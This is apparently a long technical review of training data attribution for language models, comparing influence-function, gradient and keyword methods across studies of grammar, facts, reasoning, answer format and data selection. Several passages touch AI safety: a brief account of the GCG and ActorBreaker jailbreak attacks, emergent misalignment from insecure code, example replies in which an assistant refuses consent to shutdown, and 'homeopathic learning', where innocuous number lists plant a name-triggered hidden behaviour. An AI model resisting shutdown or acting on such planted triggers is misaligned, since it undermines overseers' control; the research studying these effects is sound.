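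Finally, Li and colleagues argue that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data each moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the first raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points and the second by 90.71. This shows that distance is a poor measure of behaviour, but an influence score also depends on direction. It multiplies the predicted movement by the query's gradient, so two movements of the same length can have very different scores. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so they had moved in nearly perpendicular directions.

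The paper is good evidence against using unscaled scores to search a fine-tuning set, especially when comparing internal representations takes less computation. It is weaker evidence against influence functions in general. Kowal and colleagues later had more success with EK-FAC on fine-tuned models of similar size and confirmed their results by retraining.

### Removing a grammatical pattern before training

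Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to verify the cause before testing the scores. They trained GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They ran a three-step test for each of four grammatical patterns.

1. Find the training sentences that contain the pattern. Train one model on all the text and another without those sentences.
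2. Give both models pairs of sentences that differ only in the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the pairs for which the full model gives the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model does not.
3. Score 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Count how many of the top ten contain the pattern.

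The table gives the results for 5.6 billion tokens. The accuracy columns cover all the sentence pairs, and the last three columns give the average percentage of the top ten that contained the pattern. All three methods used compressed gradients scaled to length one.

| Pattern and example | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | No curvature correction | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
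| Quantifiers: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

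K-FAC did best on every pattern. On wh-islands, the uncorrected gradients retrieved more than twice as many of the right sentences as TrackStar, although Sindlinger and colleagues call the uncorrected gradients consistently the weakest.

BM25, a keyword search, served as a baseline. For reflexives, every sentence it retrieved had the pattern. It matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns. Its perfect score on reflexives is little evidence of what taught the model the rule, because the sentences in a reflexive pair differ in one word and the researchers had identified reflexive sentences by searching for such words. Any sentence with "himself" therefore counted as correct. The sentences in the polarity pair differ in the word "not", which also occurs in many sentences without a polarity item.

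#### Facts

The researchers used the same method for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Their original corpus supported few of the facts in their benchmark, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned only if a model ranked the right answer first for three different phrasings. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both of its entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common.

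At most 35% of the top ten sentences from the original corpus mentioned both entities, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, closely followed by K-FAC. These figures are low but far above chance, because the researchers removed about 3,600 Wikipedia sentences per known fact and mixed each fact's sentences with 5 million others, so a random choice would be right less than about 0.1% of the time. BM25 again did worse than the best influence method. The correct and incorrect statements differ only in the answer, so BM25 could not distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France.

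#### Was the removed text really the cause?

The retraining shows that the supposed causes were often incomplete. The Wikipedia model got 659 of the facts right, and the filtered model still got 398 of those right. Sindlinger and colleagues left these 398 out of the retrieval test, along with every other query that both models got right.

Chance affected the remaining queries too. For reflexives, the largest full model was right and the filtered model wrong on 354 pairs, but the reverse was true for 103. If random differences between the runs cause errors equally often in both directions, roughly 100 of the 354 pairs may have nothing to do with the removed sentences. The two models started from the same parameters but read their data in different orders. The researchers trained each model only once and name the single seed as a limitation. They also had no control model trained with the same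 number of sentences removed at random.

The smallest models, with 68 million tokens, give a stronger reason for caution. Removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy on reflexives from 58.1% to 61.7%, so nothing suggests these sentences had taught the model the rule. Yet the scores retrieved a larger share of them than in the largest model. The scores can therefore find sentences that contain a pattern even when retraining does not show that those sentences mattered. Across the study, retrieval usually worked better for pairs that depended on the removed sentences than for other pairs, but the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

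The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, 62% of the sentences the wh-island filter selected had the pattern, and the filter found 62% of the sentences that had it. Some of the scores' apparent successes and failures may therefore be misclassified.

#### Indirect evidence

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were related to the pattern without containing it. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" links a boy with a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself". For polarity items, these sentences had only a negation or only a polarity item. The retraining experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* suggest that such sentences can affect what a model learns. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

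The evidence for facts is harder to interpret. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Mentions of a city may make a model more likely to give that city as an answer, whatever the question. But 22% of the sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling the gradients to length one, which favours very short texts. A smaller group of sentences expressed the right relation but with the wrong entity, such as "capital of" Germany when the query was about France, or with no entity at all.

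The rankings also depended on how K-FAC was implemented. The researchers compared query batching, which Grosse and colleagues had used, with two versions that compress the candidates' gradients. On 16 pairs per pattern, the rank correlations between query batching and the compressed versions ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, while the compressed versions correlated with each other at 0.90 or more. Query batching was never the best at finding sentences with the pattern, though it was at most 6 percentage points behind.

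### Removing data that weakens safety training

Fine-tuning on apparently harmless instructions can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to search Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, for those responsible.

Their method simplifies LoRIF by dropping the curvature correction, using only the last four blocks of layers, and storing 64 numbers per layer. They computed the gradients with a 600-million-parameter model in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They grouped 43,469 unsafe replies from another dataset into clusters and scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. Then they removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned four other models on the rest.

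To measure safety, they used GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to comply. The table gives average success rates over three seeds, in percent.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge model | 20% removed by an earlier gradient method | 20% removed by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
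| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 (1 billion) | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The new method had the lowest success rate for all four models. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall from 47.7 to 37.0 for Qwen. The largest model had a larger relative fall, about 40%, but removing random examples produced almost half of that fall.

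A second attack, ActorBreaker, starts with harmless questions and steers the conversation towards a harmful one. Compared with random removal, the new method lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 2.7 to 6 percentage points. Each difference is only about two standard errors, but all four are in the same direction. The models did about as well as before on most tests of general ability, mathematics, programming and medicine.

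The earlier gradient method scores an example by its similarity to unsafe replies minus its similarity to safe ones. It did worse, although the subtraction should isolate unsafe behaviour better. It is unclear from this comparison why, since the two methods also differ in other ways, such as their use of clusters.

Removing more data eventually made the results worse. On the smaller Llama model, the success rate fell to 35.0% after removing the top 5%, 33.7% after 10% and 30.3% after 20%, but rose to 39.0% after 40%, slightly above the rate with all the data. When the judge model chose what to remove, the rate was lowest at 10% and reached 43.0% at 40%. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that gradients identify more damaging examples than a judge that reads the text. That is plausible, but they did not report results for random removal at each of these sizes.

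The filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests. One removed example is a plain refusal to help with an illegal request. Such refusals share a subject with unsafe replies but teach the opposite behaviour. The experiment shows that the 188,000 removed examples together made the models less safe, but many individual scores could still be wrong.

#### Insecure code

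A smaller experiment in the same paper uses a known cause of emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code does not cause such misalignment. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of each kind and measured how similar their gradients were to those of a misaligned model's harmful replies. They report the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 would be chance.

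The probability that an insecure code example ranked above a secure one was 0.865 for a fine-tuned Mistral model and 0.604 for a fine-tuned Qwen model. Before fine-tuning on the insecure code, it was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. Scoring the examples with the fine-tuned Qwen model against Mistral's harmful replies, instead of Qwen's own, lowered the probability from 0.604 to 0.247, so the secure code usually ranked higher.

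The Mistral result is impressive because neither kind of code resembles the harmful replies. But the models were fine-tuned on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, which could make the two sets' gradients differ for reasons unrelated to the harmful replies. Reddy and colleagues also did not retrain without the highest-scoring code to see whether the bad behaviour disappeared.

### When two runs differ more than one example matters

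All three studies test the scores on groups of examples. Testing a single example is much harder because of the variation between runs.

Suppose the log-probability of a completion varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example lowers its average by 0.01. With n runs for each version of the data, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1·√(2/n). For the effect to be twice this error, the researcher needs 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. If removing 30 similar examples together lowers the average by 0.3, one run of each version is enough.

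Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the effect of an example as a change in the distribution of the target quantity over many runs. A researcher can measure the change in its average or variance, or the distance between the distributions with and without the example. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the next point barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A score based only on the average would miss most of that effect.

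This offers another explanation for the poor correlations with leave-one-out retraining. In a small experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed single examples and compared the predicted outputs with the actual ones. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but strong when they averaged both over many seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out tests are noisy, not that attribution methods cannot predict their results.

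Using the same seed for both runs does not fully solve the problem. Removing one example can shift all the later examples into different batches, and small differences early in training can grow until the two models differ greatly. Averaging scores over seeds also helped when Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove from a classifier's training set. Removing images chosen with scores averaged over ten models improved accuracy more than removing images chosen with a single model's scores.

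These experiments used small regression models, image classifiers and an image generator. Even ten pretraining runs of a large language model would be far too expensive, so a researcher usually has one sample from the distribution and cannot measure its spread.

### MAGIC: following one run from beginning to end

A different approach is to ask what would have happened in one particular run, with all its random choices fixed. Unrolled differentiation can answer this, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues write it as a running calculation over the steps of plain gradient descent:

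r_new = (I − η·H)·r + (η/B)·a

Here r is the change in the parameters per unit of weight removed from the example. H is the Hessian of the current batch's average loss, B is the batch size, and a is the example's gradient. The program adds the last term only when the batch contains the example.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, and the loss ½(θ − x)² starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.5, first on the value 4 and then on 10. The first step moves θ to 2 and the second to 6. For the 4, r is −2 after the first step and −1 after the second, so removing the 4 should lower the final θ by 1. This is exactly right, since training on the 10 alone would end at θ = 5.

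The ordinary influence formula gives the opposite answer. It uses only the final model, where θ = 6 and the 4 appears to pull θ down, so it predicts that removing the 4 would raise θ by 1. In the actual run, θ started below 4, so the 4 pulled it up.

This forward calculation gives one example's effect on every target quantity, but it must be repeated for each example. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backwards from a single target quantity and gets the effects of all the examples in one pass. In the small example, it would begin with the final θ and find that a movement in the second step carries through to it fully and a movement in the first step carries through by half. The 4 moved θ by 2 in the first step, so its effect is 1. The 10 moved θ by 4 in the second step, so its effect is 4.

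MAGIC uses the training run itself and does not need an approximate inverse Hessian, a converged model or a damping term. This makes it useful for checking methods that need less computation. But it must work back through the whole run, which requires the parameters at every step, and each new query needs another pass. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their study because it does not scale well to many queries. MAGIC also still computes a derivative, so it can be wrong if removing an example changes the run a lot.

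#### Comparing the methods

Liu and colleagues tested several methods against leave-one-out retraining. They continued training GPT-2 on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the same run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. For each of 64 other passages, they measured the rank correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in loss. Because these changes were small, they used high-precision arithmetic and switched off dropout, a source of randomness in training.

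The average correlation was 0.833 for MAGIC, as implemented in the Bergson library, and 0.845 for the AdamW formula of Deng and colleagues. The AdamW formula also tracks an example's effect through the training run, and it took less time. The difference in correlation is too small to show that either method is more accurate in general. Using only a random selection of gradient entries saved time but lowered the correlation. Keeping 8,192 entries per layer instead of 512 improved the AdamW formula's results for GPT-2 and two larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

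Among the methods that use only the final model, K-FAC again has some advantage. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC's scores agreed with the leave-one-out effect more closely than TrackStar's did in fine-tuning experiments by Bergson's developers. This matches the results for grammar but not for facts, where TrackStar was slightly better at finding the right sentences.

The high correlations for MAGIC and the AdamW formula come from a training run of only 16 steps (512 passages in batches of 32), while pretraining takes many thousands. Deng and colleagues found that errors accumulate over the steps after the model trains on an example, so both methods would probably be less accurate for text from early in pretraining.

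## What high-scoring examples share with the query

Retraining can show whether the top-ranked texts affected a model, but not what they have in common with the query. They might share its meaning, wording or format. Suppose the query is an assistant's step-by-step answer to how many clips Natalia sold in April and May. A court document about the clips on a lift cable shares a word with this answer, a puzzle about adding up people's friends shares the arithmetic, and a recipe in numbered steps shares only the layout. If scores mostly reflect layout, recipes could rank highly in a search for the source of a model's arithmetic.

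### Shared words in small models, shared themes in large ones

Grosse and colleagues used the same queries to compare the most influential pretraining passages across models of different sizes. The table describes some of the passages they show for the smallest and largest models.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant does not consent to being shut down | Passages about Anglican bishops and Israeli politics, with words such as "continue" and "existing" | A science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal wants its crew to stay; a story about a man close to dying of thirst |
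| An assistant rejects a trade between being helpful and being harmless | A comment about parody that contains "race to the bottom" | An article on designing safe goals for a cleaning robot |
| An assistant works out how many clips Natalia sold | A court document about clips in a lift accident | A solution to a trigonometry problem; a puzzle about average numbers of friends |
| A program for binary search | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another programming language |

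Single passages also had less influence in the larger model. For the trade query, the smaller model's passage scored 0.681, which means one more copy in the training data would roughly double the probability of the reply. The larger model's passage scored 0.126, which means one more copy would raise the probability by about 13%.

The pattern was different for simple facts, where the top 100 passages often contained the fact itself. For models of every size, the high-scoring passages for "Inflation is often measured using" included some that mention the Consumer Price Index.

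The evidence for abstraction comes mainly from reading passages, and the researchers chose which ones to show. For the clips query, they skipped five of the smaller model's passages because these only repeated words such as "add". They also usually left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, since these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether such passages rank highly because of an error or because they really matter. A passage that matches the query in only one phrase could easily fall into this group, so the examples may understate the role of wording for both model sizes.

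A translation test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same research, describes how the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the original query's top ten English passages influenced the translations. This influence grew considerably with model size. Shared words cannot explain it, because the translations and the passages have almost none. But the researchers reported this kind of test for only two queries.

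Even passages that shared the query's meaning had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A sentence that begins with "George Washington" and ends with "the first President of the United States" should therefore have almost no influence on a query that gives the office and asks for the name. Matches were most abstract in the middle layers and closer to the query's wording in the first and last layers. Methods that save time by using only the last layers may therefore find more texts that merely share words with the query.

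The replies about shutdown and the trade came from a fine-tuned assistant that was larger than all four models in the study. The scores describe how pretraining made such replies possible, but they cannot explain why the assistant gave those replies instead of others.

### Procedures instead of answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve maths problems by recalling answers or by applying a learned method. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) with EK-FAC. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. The smaller model's maths questions were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had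 the same slope questions and some linear equations.

If a model recalls answers, the influential documents should contain the answer and differ from question to question. If it applies a method, the same documents should be influential for every question that calls for that method.

The document scores for two maths questions of the same type were often positively correlated, most strongly for questions about slopes in the larger model. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation between maths questions, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the maths questions but required no reasoning. The scores for these questions mostly showed no correlation. They still attribute some of the correlation between maths questions to the formatting of the steps.

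They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranking documents for each question. They found the answers to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For maths, they found the answers to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

The absence of maths answers from the top 500 documents is little evidence against recall unless the answers appear elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A partial search found answers to individual steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and equations, it found answers to only three steps, so the evidence against recall is much stronger for arithmetic than for the other two tasks.

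The best evidence that high-scoring documents share a procedure with the query comes from the slope questions. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such documents appeared 51 times in the larger model's lists, but only eight were different. The 20 questions differ mainly in their numbers, so they are closer to one test repeated 20 times than to 20 separate tests. Even so, eight relevant documents out of 5 million would be very unlikely to reach the top 100 by chance.

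Ruis and colleagues also found that pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the top-ranked documents for maths as in the pretraining data, and other sources of code were twice as common. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so these findings do not show that more code would improve a model's reasoning.

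The researchers did not retrain the models without the influential pretraining documents, but they did test the scores on fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the highest-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. They acknowledge that the full pretraining data could contain rare, highly influential documents with the answers, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

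### The effect of answer format

Benchmarks usually make it hard to separate format from content, because tests of similar knowledge often use the same kind of question. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* varied the two independently. The researchers took five benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting a program's output, and rewrote each one in seven answer formats. The formats belonged to three classes:

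- **Binary judgement:** True/False or Yes/No.
- **Choice of four options:** labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured text:** JSON, a format for data in which an answer might be {"answer": "Paris"}.

The researchers took 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 datasets, computed each example's gradient on the answer tokens only, and measured the cosine between every pair of examples from different datasets.

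Gradients of single examples are noisy, so even two examples from the same dataset can have a low cosine. The researchers assumed that each gradient combines a direction common to its dataset with independent noise. They estimated the cosine between the common directions of datasets A and B as

c_AB / √(c_A·c_B)

where c_AB is the average cosine between examples from the two datasets, and c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if c_A is 0.04, c_B is 0.09 and c_AB is 0.024, the corrected cosine is 0.024/0.06 = 0.4.

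The corrected cosine was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format. For the same benchmark in formats from different classes, it was near 0, about the same as for datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format. The pattern held in eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. It was also present early in pretraining and remained after fine-tuning.

The result is less damaging to gradient methods than it may seem. A dataset's corrected cosine with itself is 1 by definition, and changing the benchmark while keeping the format lowers it to 0.4, so content still matters a great deal among examples with the same format. The corrected figures also describe whole datasets, whereas a search ranks single examples, whose cosines are much lower and noisier. Finally, the gradients covered only the answer. When that was a single letter, the format determined most of what the model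 had to learn.

#### What LESS selected

The paper also examined the fine-tuning data that LESS selected for three benchmarks. The candidate pool contained no examples from the benchmarks, but the examples LESS selected were more likely than the rest to have the benchmark's answer format. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Share of pool | Overrepresentation | Approximate share of selection |
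|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

Despite the figure of 3.7, only about 3% of the examples selected for MMLU had letter answers, and LESS left out more than 80% of the letter-answer examples in the pool. The drop in long answers, from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection, was more important. It fits the earlier finding that LESS chose very short examples for this benchmark.

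The labels are also imperfect. A program assigned them by fixed rules, and they matched a person's labels on 27 of 30 examples. Labelling every example from one reasoning collection as step-by-step would lower the figure for BBH from 2.4 to 1.7.

Xia and colleagues argued that LESS goes beyond surface features and finds examples of the reasoning a task requires. The format results cast doubt on that explanation, but not on the improvements Xia and colleagues measured. The paper reporting the format results acknowledges that examples in the right format often raise benchmark scores, and that its experiments covered only question answering in English. It includes no training experiments to measure how much of LESS's benefit comes from format.

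### Supporting a fact and influencing an answer

A passage supports a fact if a reader could learn the fact from it. It influences the model's answer if training on it makes the answer more likely. Chang and colleagues measured both support and influence for the passages that different methods retrieved from English C4.

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures support. It is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting passage. If the first supporting passages for three queries rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. The tail-patch score measures influence, in percentage points. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search method, and Gecko, a separate model that compares the meanings of texts.

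| Method | MRR | Queries with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was far better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's did. A language model judged which passages supported a fact. Its error rates in a hand-checked sample were 13% and 11%, too low to explain BM25's large lead in finding supporting passages.

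In the test on Wikipedia sentences, training on a sentence TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for a sentence known to state the fact. Even a perfect search for supporting text would therefore have found sentences with less influence than TrackStar's.

#### Names and common answers

One reason is that a model can guess an answer from general expectations, known as priors. Someone called Lars Johansson probably speaks Swedish, and TrackStar's top passage for that query was a family record about a Lars Johan Larsson. Similarly, a page that repeats a common answer such as "English" could make the model more likely to give that answer to any question about a language. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", the third-ranked passage was a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English" with small variations.

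Overall, 62% of TrackStar's top ten passages contained at least part of the answer's name. The share that stated the fact depended on how common the fact was. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one name.

Other passages repeated the form of the statement or supplied a step towards the answer. For a query about whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. These passages resemble the indirect evidence in the grammar experiments. Other top passages had no visible connection to the query. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded,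 the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and films.

#### What the tail-patch score favours

The comparison with BM25 favours TrackStar because the tail-patch score measures the effect of one training step, which is close to what gradients predict, while BM25 uses no information about the model. The test also starts from the finished model, so it cannot show which passages the model originally learned the fact from.

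The score also doesn't show whether the effect is specific to the query. If a passage makes "English" a more likely answer to every question about languages, the score for each question still counts the full effect.

As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top results more often stated the fact, which narrowed the gap between support and influence. This fits the evidence that larger models rely less on superficial matches, but the gap was still large even for the model with 8 billion parameters.

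### Different methods find different texts

If gradient similarity mostly reflected wording or topic, it should rank texts much as a text search does. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate models that compare the meanings of texts, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then compared the methods' scores for 1,000 examples per dataset.

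The gradient rankings were almost uncorrelated with those from the separate text models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% combined a word-based method with a text model.

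Schoenegger and Roth's test does not establish their suggestion that methods can disagree about the full ranking but still agree on which of two examples matters more. For each query, they fitted a separate predictor whose only input was the difference between one method's scores for the two examples, so it could do little more than follow that method's order or reverse it. The predictor would be almost perfectly accurate even if the other method ranked every example in exactly the opposite order.

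The comparison between plain gradients and gradients with a curvature correction showed high pairwise accuracy but negligible average rank correlation. That can happen if the two methods rank examples similarly for some queries and in roughly reverse order for others. Two methods that both use gradients can therefore disagree about which examples help.

The researchers also read the nearest examples for 60 pairs of methods and queries. On maths and code, agreement between methods often reflected a similar layout, such as breaking a problem into steps. On reading and factual questions, it more often reflected the type of question or answer, such as a reply saying that the text lacks the necessary information. Gradient methods sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date. These differ in topic, but both are standard replies that developers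 want a model to learn. BM25 instead often matched instructions that recurred throughout a dataset.

These observations suggest that gradients can reflect the kind of reply a fine-tuning example teaches, as well as its format. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to test the rankings, so the disagreement does not show which family of methods is most accurate.

### How far the findings conflict

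The evidence that high-scoring examples share abstract content with the query comes from pretraining text, while the evidence that they share its format comes from fine-tuning examples. Every token of a pretraining passage contributes to its gradient, so a thousand words about a computer that wants company can resemble a reply about shutdown in many ways. A one-letter fine-tuning answer has little besides its format to compare.

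The methods also differ in whether they correct for curvature. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues both used EK-FAC, which gives less weight to directions in which the training loss has high curvature. These are likely to include the directions that represent format, because format is common to many examples. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* compared gradients without a curvature correction, so its results apply most directly to plain gradient cosines. TrackStar's adjustment for features common to all the queries improved its search for facts, which suggests that a correction can remove some of the effect of a shared template. Nobody has repeated the format experiment with EK-FAC on pretraining text.

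The evidence on reasoning conflicts, because a worked solution has both a procedure and a layout. A document that solves a slope problem step by step could rank highly for either reason. The JavaScript function is better evidence for procedure, since it looks quite different from an answer in English sentences. However, the formatting of the steps did explain some of the correlation between maths questions, and the seven answer formats did not include step-by-step reasoning.

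A researcher can check a search for this problem by adding control queries with the same layout but different content. If a slope calculation and a recipe, both written as numbered steps, have the same top-ranked texts, those texts are weak evidence of where the model learned to calculate slopes.

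## Combined effects: what one score per example leaves out

A search scores training examples one at a time, but a developer usually acts on many at once, for instance by filtering out the thousand highest-scoring ones. The combined effect is normally predicted by adding up the scores, which assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set.

Adding up the effects of removing individual examples can give the wrong answer when the training data contains duplicates. If a fact is found only on a web page that appears twice in the data, removing just one copy may change nothing. Adding the two effects then predicts that removing both copies would also change nothing, but a model trained without either copy would not learn the fact.

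In a less extreme version, each copy of the page raises a single parameter θ by 2, and the model gives the right completion with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ is −2 without the page, 0 with one copy and 2 with both, so the probability is 0.12, 0.5 or 0.88. The table shows how removing one or both copies from the training data changes the log-probability of that completion.

| Removed | Predicted by influence scores | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Actual change |
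|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Both copies | −0.48 | −1.13 | −2.00 |

Even the exact leave-one-out effects add up to little more than half of the actual change, so more accurate scores for single examples would not solve the problem.

### The term that the sum drops

The influence score uses only the slope of the query's loss. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, also include its curvature. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹aᵢ, where aᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss. Removing a group S from n training examples then changes the query's loss by about

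(1/n)·Σᵢ q·uᵢ + (1/(2n²))·Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·(H_q uⱼ)

where the sums run over the members of S and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. The log-probability changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The first part is the usual sum of scores. The second part, the interaction term, has an entry for every pair of examples, including each example paired with itself. Where the query's loss curves upwards, the entry is positive if the two examples move the parameters in similar directions.

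Removing two copies instead of one doubles the first part and quadruples the second. For the duplicated page, the predictions become −0.45 for one copy and −1.32 for both. These are much closer to the actual changes, but still too small, because the curvature changes as θ moves.

If a developer adds the group instead of removing it, only the first part changes sign. A set of helpful near-copies therefore helps less than you would expect from adding up its scores. Heo and colleagues also prove that, for classifiers, two similar examples with the same label are redundant, while two with different labels help more together than separately because they show where the boundary between the classes is.

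The formula's interaction term improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects in all six combinations of datasets and small models tested, by up to 0.67. The actual effects were measured by retraining each model from scratch without certain groups of examples. These groups were chosen to contain similar examples, on which ordinary scores do badly, so the gain for random groups may be smaller.

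The same term can help choose fine-tuning data. Heo and colleagues picked 5% of the LESS candidate pool for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), adding one example at a time and penalising candidates similar to those already chosen. The table gives the average score on seven tests and the scores on two of them.

| Selection method | Average of seven tests | GSM8K (school maths) | SQuAD (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
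| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 75.8 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 19.4 | 76.9 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 | 76.7 |
| Similar internal representations (RDS+) | 61.1 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 | 79.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random. Redundancy among the chosen examples is one likely reason, but the interaction term also pairs each candidate with itself, which lowers the scores of candidates that would change the parameters a lot. Some of the improvement from using this term may therefore come from excluding outliers, as it does when a method scales gradients to length one.

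The formula lets the query's loss vary nonlinearly with the total change in the parameters. But it still calculates that change by adding up the contributions of individual examples, which assumes that each example's contribution does not depend on the others.

### Examples that work only in combination

That assumption fails badly in *homeopathic learning*, which researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Truthful AI and other institutions described in November 2026. It builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) define as a model learning traits from model-generated data that has no meaningful connection to them. For example, a student model can come to prefer owls by training on number sequences from a teacher model that prefers owls.

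In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the student answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't mention him. The effect grew stronger as more clean lists were added, even though they contained no trace of German.

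Training on the original lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the German answers. The name was essential, since these answers disappeared when the researchers removed names from all the prompts.

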